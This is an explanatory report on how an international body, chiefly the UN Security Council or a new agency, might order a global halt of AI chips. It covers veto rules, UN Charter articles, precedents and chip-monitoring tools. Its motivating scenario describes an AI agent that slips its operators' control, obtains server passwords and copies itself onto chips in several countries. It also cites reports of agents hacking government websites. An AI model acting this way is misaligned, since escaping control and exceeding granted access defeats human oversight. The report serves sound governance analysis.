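# Decision rules for an international body ordering a global halt of AI chips

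## What a global chip halt is and what its decision rule must settle

A global halt of AI chips is a proposed emergency measure in which an international body would order a shutdown of the processors that run advanced artificial intelligence, in many countries at once and for a stated time. No body has the power to give such an order today. The idea comes up in debates about what governments could do if an AI system escaped its operators' control. Much of the difficulty is deciding who may give the order and on what terms, because an order could stop useful work across the world without good cause or come too late to achieve anything.

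An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running large AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running is the computation done each time someone uses it. Most AI chips are in data centres, often thousands in one building, and their owners rent many of them out over the internet to customers anywhere. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply. The American company NVIDIA sells the best-known AI chips, its graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA has said that its own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of them, and Digital Watch's *NVIDIA expands global AI Cloud network to support sovereign and agentic AI* describes a network of partner companies that spans six continents.

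A halt order requires AI chips in more than one country to stop working for a stated time. A host state is a state that has some of those chips on its territory. The decision rule sets the terms on which an international body may issue the order, including what happens if its members cannot agree.

### Why a halt would have to cross borders

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that can act only while chips are running it. Stopping the chips therefore stops the model, even if nobody yet understands what it is doing or how to repair it. But anyone who has the file can copy it, so the halt has to reach every chip that is running a copy.

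An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks online with little human direction. Suppose an agent in a Virginia data centre begins to act against its operators' wishes, obtains passwords for rented servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil, and starts copies of itself there. American officials can shut down the data centre in Virginia, but the other copies will keep running and can start new ones wherever they find free chips, including in Virginia once the power is back. To stop them all, four governments have to act at about the same time, and none has authority in the others' territory.

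The incidents that caught governments' attention in 2026 were smaller than the case that calls for a global halt, in which a system has copied itself onto chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists out-of-control agents among the dangers that worry both Washington and Beijing, along with the hacking of infrastructure and the use of AI to help build bioweapons. It says the American laboratory OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds several US government pages and similar reports about other laboratories. These agents reached targets abroad, but neither account describes a system that had copied itself onto foreign chips, so the argument for a global halt is so far an extrapolation. Where one company controls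 every running copy, that company or its own government can stop them all, and an international order adds little.

People can also move their work across borders as easily as a runaway program could, so the case for a global halt does not depend entirely on self-copying. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export-control rules against this practice. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the department wanted to stop firms from getting round its restrictions by renting computers in third countries, and that exporters of advanced chips now need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a company can use compute abroad without importing any components. Likewise, if only one country halted its chips,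 a user there could keep a dangerous system running by renting chips abroad by the hour.

The United States also could not bring about a global halt just by pressing its own chip companies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for NVIDIA's H200 chip while Chinese firms build their own. Bessent thought those firms were many years behind, but a halt imposed through an American supplier would still miss the chips they make. He also argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were using. A government that thinks this way will be slow to stop its own chips while a rival's keep running. Perhaps the most practical reason for a common order is that each state would halt on the understanding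 that the others were halting too.

### Orders to states and direct control of chips

The term "global halt" refers to two different arrangements. In one, the international body sends its order to governments. Each host state uses its own law to instruct the data centres on its territory, the operators shut down the machines, and the government reports back. Operators can already do their part, since they routinely switch off their own servers remotely. The weak points are the people who must carry out the order. A minister may refuse, or may find that no statute lets the ministry close a private data centre at short notice. Whatever the voting rule, every host state can in practice exempt itself by doing nothing.

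In the other arrangement, the body disables the chips itself by sending them a signal, and the host state's officials play no part. The chips need circuitry or built-in software that accepts the signal, and somebody has to keep the cryptographic keys that authorise it. States would consent years earlier, when they admitted such chips to their territory, and a government that changed its mind on the day could not easily keep its chips running. The drawback is that a mistaken order also takes effect everywhere, with no official in between to query it.

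NVIDIA, the industry's leading supplier, rejects the second arrangement. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company denied that its chips contained any means of remote shutdown and argued that they never should. It argued that a built-in switch is a single point of failure, because anyone who broke into it could turn off hospitals' and companies' machines, and that customers who knew about the switch would stop trusting the product. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and that kept a way in for the government. Researchers soon found flaws that let outsiders tamper with it. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest, and part of its case concerns switches that work without the owner's knowledge or consent, which would not describe a mechanism that states had set out openly in a treaty. The objection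 about a single point of failure still applies, because even a publicly agreed switch would need keys, which attackers would have strong reasons to steal.

NVIDIA offers a tool for monitoring chips, called Fleet Intelligence. Operators install a small program on their servers that collects readings of power, temperature, workload and errors and sends them to a service run by NVIDIA. On the company's two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the hardware also supplies digitally signed measurements of its own configuration. A second NVIDIA service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, so the operator can check whether the chip is genuine and whether anyone has tampered with it. NVIDIA says the monitoring program is read-only and changes no settings on the machine. In an earlier post presenting the tool as optional for customers, NVIDIA also said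 that it does not affect how the chips operate.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some customers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI must use the tool to show which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The aim is to catch smuggling. NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than it runs in its own cloud. TecnoAndroid notes that the company gave neither a starting date nor an exact method for checking location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that it disclosed no penalties for providers who fail to comply.

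None of these tools can halt a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, makes the same point in defending a separate proposal for location checks. It says that a chip moved to a forbidden place would keep computing, and the check would not show what it was computing. Still, such tools might help with a halt order indirectly, because a body that wants chips stopped must first know where they are and then whether they have stopped. Readings of power and workload could in principle show whether the machines that send them have stopped. At present those readings go to the operator and to an American company, which China or any other wary host state would be unlikely to accept as inspector.

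### Eight things to settle

With today's chips, a global halt is an order that states carry out. Whoever writes the rule for issuing that order must decide eight matters, and leaving any of them undecided usually favours inaction. The example of the agent with copies in four countries illustrates each one.

1. Who may propose a halt. The United States, where the trouble began, would probably know first and might have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. If only governments may propose, some emergencies will find no proposer. If the staff of an agency or the company itself may do so, there will be more alarms, and more of them will be false.

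2. What evidence the proposer must bring. In the first hours most of it sits in the records of one laboratory and a few cloud providers. The rule has to state how convincing it must be and who vouches for it. Where states have agreed on a condition in advance, somebody must still declare that the condition has come about; that person or body is the certifier.

3. Who decides. It could be the UN Security Council, the council of a new agency, or the agency's head alone. With an automatic trigger nobody decides on the day, because states have already agreed on a condition whose occurrence starts the halt without a new vote.

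4. By what majority. A rule of unanimity hands every member a veto, the power to block what all the others support; some bodies give a veto to a few members only. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, by population, money, compute or another measure. Shares of votes can mislead. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51, any two of them can carry it, so the smallest has the same voting power as the others: its vote changes the outcome just as often.

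5. Within what time. The agent can start a new copy while diplomats are still waiting for instructions from their capitals. A deadline of an hour rules out most kinds of consultation, and one of a week rules out most uses of a halt.

6. What happens if the deciders reach no decision. Ordinarily the proposal fails and the chips keep running. A reversed default turns this round: the measure takes effect unless a vote stops it. Delay then works for the halt, and the members who want to block it have to find the votes.

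7. How long the halt lasts. It may end on a fixed date, or continue until someone certifies that the danger has passed. A provisional order takes effect at once and lapses unless a council confirms it.

8. Who reviews it. A court or a panel might be able to lift the halt while it is in force, or might only examine it afterwards and decide whether the owners of the idle chips deserve compensation.

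The answers depend on one another. States may accept thin evidence for an order that lapses after two days but would reject the same evidence for an order that runs until further notice. A high voting threshold is much less of an obstacle to a halt if the halt has already begun and the votes are needed to end it. Knowing only that a proposed body would act "by a two-thirds vote" is therefore not very informative, because the vote may come before or after the halt begins, and silence may count for either side.

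A decision rule can fail in two ways. A false halt is one the body orders when there is no emergency. A missed halt is a real emergency in which nobody orders a halt in time, either because the deciders are wrong about the facts or because they are still arguing. Neither term implies blame, since a council can act sensibly on alarming evidence and still order a false halt. If a host state ignores a timely order, the result may be just as bad as a missed halt, but a better voting rule would not have prevented it.

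For a given quality of evidence, steps that reduce missed halts tend to increase false ones, and vice versa. Allowing more proposers, requiring a smaller majority and setting a shorter deadline all reduce missed halts but admit more false ones. The right balance depends on how much harm each failure does, and the harm from a false halt depends heavily on which chips the order covers. NVIDIA, arguing against kill switches, lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the machines that contain its GPUs. Much of that equipment is outside data centres, so a carefully drawn order would not cover it. It is harder to exempt particular users within a data centre. In a post on its cloud partners, NVIDIA says they serve sectors including health care, telecommunications and financial services, and an order that shut down a whole building would cut off those customers as well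 as the dangerous system.

Reviewers also face the problem that it can be very hard to tell afterwards whether a halt prevented a disaster or was unnecessary, since no disaster happens in either case. Failing to order a needed halt, however, leaves plain evidence. Officials who know this may come to fear needless halts more than missed ones before the first disaster, and missed halts more after it.

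### International action up to December 2026

Two initiatives of autumn 2026 come nearest to the subject, and neither gives anyone the power to halt anything.

The first is a public appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. In it, 22 leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before a model's release and for independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore founding a new international body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

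The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Russia was also missing, so none of the five states that hold a veto in the Security Council supported the appeal at its launch. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal, and it remained open to further endorsements.

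The wording on the institution partly addresses two of the eight matters. Crossing a capability threshold would trigger some unspecified action, which hints at what evidence would count, and states would meet, which suggests who might deliberate. The text contains no thresholds, names no certifier, and leaves open whether the states could decide anything when they met. As Hindustan Times observed, it is not binding and creates no agency. A capability threshold is also less suited to emergencies, because it concerns what a model is able to do, which testers can establish before release, whereas a halt order responds to something a system is already doing. Such an institution could suit the slower job of agreeing in advance on what would count as an emergency.

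The other initiative is between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The September summit in Washington added a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, and a dialogue is due in November, according to statements from both sides cited in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

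The White House fact sheet that Stan quotes does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Such a channel would be most clearly useful for reassurance. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents that nobody had directed broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A halt would require similar reassurance, because a government that suddenly switched off its largest data centres, or asked its rival to do so, would have to explain itself within minutes. A working line between named officials would let it pass on a warning and some evidence, though each government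 would still make its own decision.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* summarises the Chinese readout, which contained a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Reports of the meeting mention no agreed definition of an incident or named officials for the channel. Both governments speak of keeping AI under human control, but Trump rejects what he calls globalist regulation of it. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

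## Authorization by the Security Council, with the veto

If governments are unlikely to sign a new arms control treaty for AI, they might turn to the UN Security Council, whose authority they have already accepted. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), and the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the Council can give orders that bind every UN member, including those not on the Council. A new AI agency would bind only the states that joined it, and founding treaties often take years to ratify.

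The veto is part of the case for the Council, although critics usually treat it as the Council's great defect. Without it, nine governments could order China to shut down its data centres against its will. Chinese officials would still control the buildings. If they refused, the majority would have to back down or use force, and a war between nuclear powers could easily be worse than the emergency. The veto lets China block the order before anyone has to enforce it. Any halt order that passes is one that Washington and Beijing at least tolerate, so they are much more likely to carry it out.

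In the example of the agent that escapes from a Virginia data centre, the veto does less harm than one might expect. If the US government believes the emergency is real, it will stop its own machines and want Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil to do the same, and a Council order would oblige them to. If it does not believe the emergency is real, a vote by other countries would probably not have stopped the Virginia data centre anyway. The veto does more harm when a permanent member with few of the affected chips blocks an order over an unrelated quarrel or holds out for a concession. It also lets a government block an order that it would have reluctantly obeyed if outvoted.

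States without a veto can also have the power to resist the Council. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no veto. In 2006 the Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, but North Korea kept building them.

### From a finding to a binding order

The Council's power to give orders comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Before using it, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression under Article 39. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The fullest judicial discussion dates from 1995, when Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the international tribunal trying him. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected his plea, calling a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" and holding that the Council has very wide discretion to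 find one, within the purposes and principles of the UN. No fixed standard of proof would therefore apply to a halt order, and the evidence would suffice if it persuaded enough members.

Article 40 allows the Council to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse while the Council decides what to do. The United Nations' guide to the Council's practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, lists ceasefires and troop withdrawals as typical examples. The Tadić judges compared such measures to emergency police action and said they were meant to serve as a "holding operation", a term that fairly describes a two-day halt.

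But Article 40 is a weak basis for a halt order. The judges noted a "great controversy" over whether provisional measures are binding. They also held that these measures are limited by Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, but in the judges' view provisional measures are not enforcement. A host state could therefore reply that running a private data centre is a domestic matter.

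Article 41 provides a stronger legal basis. It covers any measure that does not involve armed force, and its examples include interrupting economic relations and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". An order to cut data centres off from the internet fits those words well. Cutting them off would keep an AI agent from spreading, but copies already inside the data centres would keep running. Switching off the chips goes beyond the examples, but the Tadić judges held that the list is only illustrative.

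The same judges reasoned that if the UN can act through its members, it can also act through its own organs, provided it has the resources. On that reasoning, Article 41 would also cover a shutdown signal that the UN itself sent to chips built to accept one.

The choice of article can also matter inside a host state. Britain's United Nations Act 1946, for example, lets the government give effect to Article 41 measures by Order in Council, without a new Act of Parliament, but it does not mention Article 40. An Article 41 measure might therefore let a minister close a private data centre overnight when the minister would otherwise have no power to do so.

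Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members must act or only some, so it could address an order only to the host states where investigators had found copies of the agent. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement, so Malaysia, for example, could not argue that an investment treaty obliged it to keep a foreign company's data centre open.

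Article 103 does not cover private contracts, such as one between a hospital and its cloud provider, so national law would have to settle who bears the loss when a halt disrupts them. The Charter also offers little to states harmed by a false halt. When the Council acts against one state, Article 50 gives other states with special economic problems a right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation.

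### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27(3) requires nine votes out of fifteen for any decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision, although the text read literally requires all five to vote in favour. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971, and a United Nations study of voting under Article 27 records cases in which permanent members abstained by choice. This would be useful in an AI emergency, because a permanent member that opposes global regulation in principle could let a halt go through without endorsing it.

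The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related provision on regional bodies. A halt order would come under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto an order to stop chips in Virginia even if a US company had caused the emergency.

The limit reflects the bargain of 1945, when the great powers were willing to let others make recommendations about their disputes but would not join an organisation that could coerce them without their consent. *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (Opinio Juris, 2008) points out that the limit makes the duty to abstain close to worthless, because the duty does not apply where the Council can give orders. Supporters of a halt could remove the vote of the state concerned by presenting the emergency as a dispute under Chapter VI,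 but the Council could then only recommend a halt.

Even within Chapter VI, states rarely invoke the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. The last clear example is from 1960, when Argentina abstained on its complaint that Israel had seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea whose wording placed it within Chapter VI. No Council member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. Australia drew attention to Article 27 seven months later, in a general debate on working methods.

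The veto also applies to ending a measure. If a resolution sets no end date, the measure continues until the Council votes to lift it, and any permanent member can block that vote. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993, when the Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date. If a chip halt were open-ended, a permanent member that was behind in AI, or that had secretly kept some machines running, could keep everyone else's chips idle. A Council resolution should therefore set an end date for the halt and require a new vote to extend it.

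### Whether a runaway program is a threat to the peace

The Charter's drafters had armies in mind in 1945, but the Council has since applied the phrase much more broadly. Three resolutions each supply part of what a chip halt would need.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council treated international terrorism in general as a threat to the peace, without naming a country. In *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, it decided under Chapter VII that "all States shall" take a series of steps at home, including to "freeze without delay" the funds of anyone who commits or attempts terrorist acts. This is perhaps the closest precedent for what a halt would require of host states, since every government had to use its own law to immobilise private property on its territory. However, banks were used to freezing individual customers' accounts, whereas a halt might close a whole data centre.

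The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) describes the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace and requires every state to forbid private groups from making or possessing them. States must also account for and secure related materials, including equipment and technology that could help someone make or use such weapons, if a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list covers them. An AI chip on a control list might therefore qualify, but only because of its possible use in weapons work, not because of any danger from AI itself. The resolution is an encouraging model because it bound all states to control goods that have mostly peaceful uses. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that a resolution was quicker than the usual treaty-making, though its effect would depend on how well states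 carried it out.

Both resolutions were aimed at people with hostile plans. An AI agent that copies itself may have no such person behind it, and in that case the 2014 Ebola outbreak is a better parallel. In Resolution 2177, the Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was itself a threat to international peace and security. The full text, included in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, does not invoke Chapter VII. The Council "calls on", "urges" and "encourages" governments to act but does not order them to. One of its main requests was that states lift travel and border restrictions.

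The Council has found a threat where there was no enemy, and it has given every state binding orders about private property and dangerous technology, but none of the three resolutions does both. A chip halt would have to. The legal step is small, because Article 39 requires a threat, not a culprit. The political step is bigger, since members accepted the Ebola finding easily, but that finding came with requests for help, not orders.

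The Council has not said how it would apply Article 39 to AI. It held its first two formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. A European diplomat told Reuters before the meeting that such risks were well within the Council's mandate, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. But the American representative told the meeting that the Council should stick to sharing good practice, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow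 more powerful*.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published that month, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". It notes that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them. The study recommends that the Council clarify those implications in advance, and says there is too little agreement among the permanent members to create a dedicated AI body. A clarification would save time in an emergency, because members would not still be arguing about whether a program can threaten the peace when they had to decide whether a particular one did.

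The Council's narrow mandate is an advantage for an emergency halt, because a majority that disliked AI for economic reasons would still have to find a threat to international peace. Some critics think the same narrowness makes the Council the wrong place to discuss AI. An article in IPS Journal objects that the September meeting left out jobs, inequality and the mental health of young people. That is a reasonable objection to making the Council a general regulator of AI.

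### The Council at its fastest

Under Article 28 of the Charter, each Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can meet at any hour. The Council has sometimes acted quickly as a result. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, it adopted *Resolution 660 (1990)*, in which it found a breach of the peace under Articles 39 and 40 and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately. Fourteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and Yemen did not take part.

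The Council could act that quickly because everyone could see the invasion and tell who was responsible without expert help. In an AI emergency, most members would have to rely on company records, probably American ones. Four days after the demand, the Council declared that Iraq had not complied and ordered all states to stop trading with it. Iraqi troops still stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove them out in early 1991.

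The Council responded just as quickly at first to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day, in Resolution 1368, it unanimously condemned the attacks and declared its readiness to take all necessary steps, but it did not order states to do anything specific. Resolution 1373 imposed binding duties on 28 September, seventeen days after the attacks. The meeting that adopted it lasted three minutes, from 10:50 to 10:53 in the evening, which shows that members had settled everything beforehand. The Council could approve a chip halt just as quickly if its members had already agreed on the text, the evidence and the exemptions.

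Binding rules on a technology have taken longer. The five permanent members debated an American draft of Resolution 1540 for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Even in the Ebola outbreak, when the Council was only making requests and 130 countries sponsored the text, the vote came twenty days after a letter from the presidents of the three worst-hit countries. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, told the meeting that cases were doubling every three weeks, so the number may have nearly doubled between the letter and the vote. An AI agent that can rent servers by the hour could spread much faster.

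Disagreement among the permanent members can delay a decision even if none of them casts a veto. In March 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide ceasefire while countries fought Covid-19. No Council member opposed a ceasefire in principle, but the Council did not endorse the idea until 1 July. The United States and China spent much of that time arguing over whether the text should mention the World Health Organization. A chip halt would involve the same two governments, with far more money and military advantage at stake.

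Such delays do not appear in a count of vetoes. Trahan (2022) writes in *Vetoes and the UN Charter* that the threat of a veto is often enough to stop a draft resolution. Security Council Report (2026) likewise stresses the decisions the Council does not make because of the veto or its threat, and its study has a section on documenting what diplomats call the pocket veto. The sponsors of a halt might never put it to a vote if they heard privately that Russia or the United States would vote no.

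### Ways round a veto

The oldest way around a veto is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 3 November 1950. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. It can meet in emergency session within 24 hours, at the request of nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's decision to call the session is procedural, so the veto does not apply.

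After a veto, the Council can refer a matter to the General Assembly within days, as it did when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on 25 February 2022. Two days later, over Russia's opposition, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its troops, but Russia did not comply.

The Assembly could not order a halt, because the Charter lets it only make recommendations on peace and security. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for these, and Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question that needs action. Still, a recommendation might achieve more for a chip halt than it did for Ukraine, because a government does not need the UN's permission to close data centres on its own territory. A call from 140 states would give willing governments a common date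 and some political cover. It would not bind unwilling ones, and a state that closed foreign-owned data centres could not rely on Article 103 against claims under an investment treaty.

Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led and members adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022, is much weaker. It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, but the veto still stands. The state that cast it can expect to have to explain itself to the whole membership, which may deter frivolous vetoes. If a danger spreads in hours, a debate up to two weeks later would mostly be about who was to blame.

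Permanent members can pledge in advance not to use the veto in certain cases. In October 2013 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that they voluntarily give it up in cases of mass atrocity. At least fifty states would ask the Secretary-General to determine that such crimes were taking place, and his confirmation would suspend the veto. Fabius exempted cases in which a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake. Under a separate 2015 code of conduct, open to all states, signatories pledge not to vote against credible resolutions to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain have signed it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

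Neither pledge covers a runaway AI system. States could write a similar pledge for AI emergencies, and Fabius's procedure would provide someone to certify them. But the United States and China both regard their AI industries as vital interests, so a pledge with his exemption for vital interests would fail in the cases that matter most. Without the exemption, neither government would be likely to sign.

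Trahan argues that some vetoes are already unlawful. The Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, and in her view that duty limits how permanent members may vote when the Council is trying to stop atrocities. The argument is stronger for genocide, which international law forbids absolutely, than for a chip halt, where a government could honestly believe that the alarm was false. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on this under Article 96. The opinion would take far too long to help in an emergency, but one obtained years earlier might make a veto harder to defend.

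Removing the veto, even for AI alone, would require amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of all members must ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members, so any of the five could block it.

### The Baruch Plan and punishment without a veto

The United States once proposed suspending the veto for a single dangerous technology. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity with military potential, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch listed violations that should be punished, including illegal possession of an atomic bomb. He insisted that no state should be able to use the veto to protect itself from punishment for them, but wanted no change to the veto in other matters. Under the plan, the United States would stop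 making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with each state punishing violations under its own law. He also rejected any weakening of the veto. In July he said that his government could not accept the American plan in whole or in part. The Soviet Union had good reason to be wary, because most of the Council's eleven members were on friendly terms with Washington and the United States would keep its bombs while inspectors went through Soviet industry. On 30 December the commission approved the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. When the commission's proposals came before the Council in June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed them.

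Some Americans also doubted Baruch's clause. Dean Acheson, whose committee had written the report that the plan drew on, later wrote that Moscow was bound to see it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could punish it only by fighting, and they could decide to do that with or without a vote.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto from punishment. A halt rule could instead remove it from the temporary order to switch machines off, and keep it for any penalty against a state that refused. A government that lost the vote would then face a demand and considerable embarrassment, but the vote would give other states no legal basis to attack it. Gromyko's other objection would remain, because a country that is behind in AI would fear that the leaders had written the rules to protect their advantage. Today the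 leading country objects as well.

### An expert finding before the vote

The Council lacks technical expertise on AI. On nuclear matters, it can draw on the expertise of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states that own them. Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the agency's head, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that the state has broken its obligations, it reports this to the Council. No state has a veto on the board, so a permanent member cannot suppress the finding, although it can still block the Council's response.

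Iran is the fullest test of this route. An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and inspections began the following February. On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 that abstained. On 4 February 2006 the board voted to report the case to the Council. The Council demanded on 31 July that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. It imposed sanctions on 23 December, fifteen months after the board's finding and more than four years after the sites were revealed.

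The July demand, Resolution 1696, is probably the closest the Council has come to a halt order. The Council told Iran to stop running a class of machines, its centrifuges, on its own territory, and the IAEA was to verify that they had stopped. The Council acted under Article 40 and said it did so to make the suspension mandatory, which weakens the argument that provisional measures cannot be binding. It gave Iran a month to comply, but Iran kept the centrifuges running.

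The sanctions that followed put pressure on Iran over years, and a later arrangement known as snapback allowed them to return without a new vote that a permanent member could veto. Such slow pressure is of some use against a weapons programme, because a state needs a long time to enrich uranium and build a bomb, but it is no use against an agent that spreads in a day.

For AI, the finding would be the more valuable half of the procedure. If inspectors trusted by both the United States and China reported that a program was running outside its operators' control on chips in four countries, members of the Council would have much less to argue about. The IAEA can make nuclear findings because its inspectors already know the sites and have years of measurements to compare with new ones. No international body has that kind of access to AI data centres. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in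 2025, but it does not inspect data centres, and the NYU study found that the Council has no systematic way to draw on such bodies.

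## Weighted voting in a new agency

A new agency with its own inspectors could supply the technical findings that the Security Council lacks, and its founding treaty could establish weighted voting instead of vetoes like the Council's. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question.

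Votes might be weighted because a halt would cost some countries much more than others. An order that idled every AI chip for two days would be very expensive for the United States and would barely affect a country with no large data centres. If every state had one vote, governments with almost no AI chips could pass the order and lose little by it. *Development and Globalization* (2016), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts developing countries' share of the votes at around 70 per cent in organisations that give each member one vote. One draft treaty on superintelligence would give its members equal votes, but the United States seems unlikely to accept that for a halt.

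The danger of not halting is distributed differently from the cost of a halt. A runaway program could cause blackouts or help someone build a bioweapon in countries that have no AI chips. A poor country with 200 million people has more lives at risk than a small rich one with a large data centre. The principle that those with the most at stake should count for more therefore supports weighting votes by compute if the stake is the cost of a halt, and by population if it is the danger of not halting.

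With weighted voting, an agency can also do without permanent vetoes like those in the Security Council. A member's ability to block a decision depends on its share of the votes, which can fall. If a decision needs q per cent of the votes, a member can block it with a share of more than 100 − q per cent and pass it alone with a share of q per cent or more. A two-thirds rule therefore gives no member a veto as long as none has more than a third of the votes.

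Every such system has drawn complaints. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue that the main reason is the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, rather than great-power politics. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A state that cares a great deal can then outvote several that care only a little. This is attractive for a halt because some states have far more at stake than others, but rich governments could afford votes more easily, and no finance ministry could work out a sensible bid within an hour.

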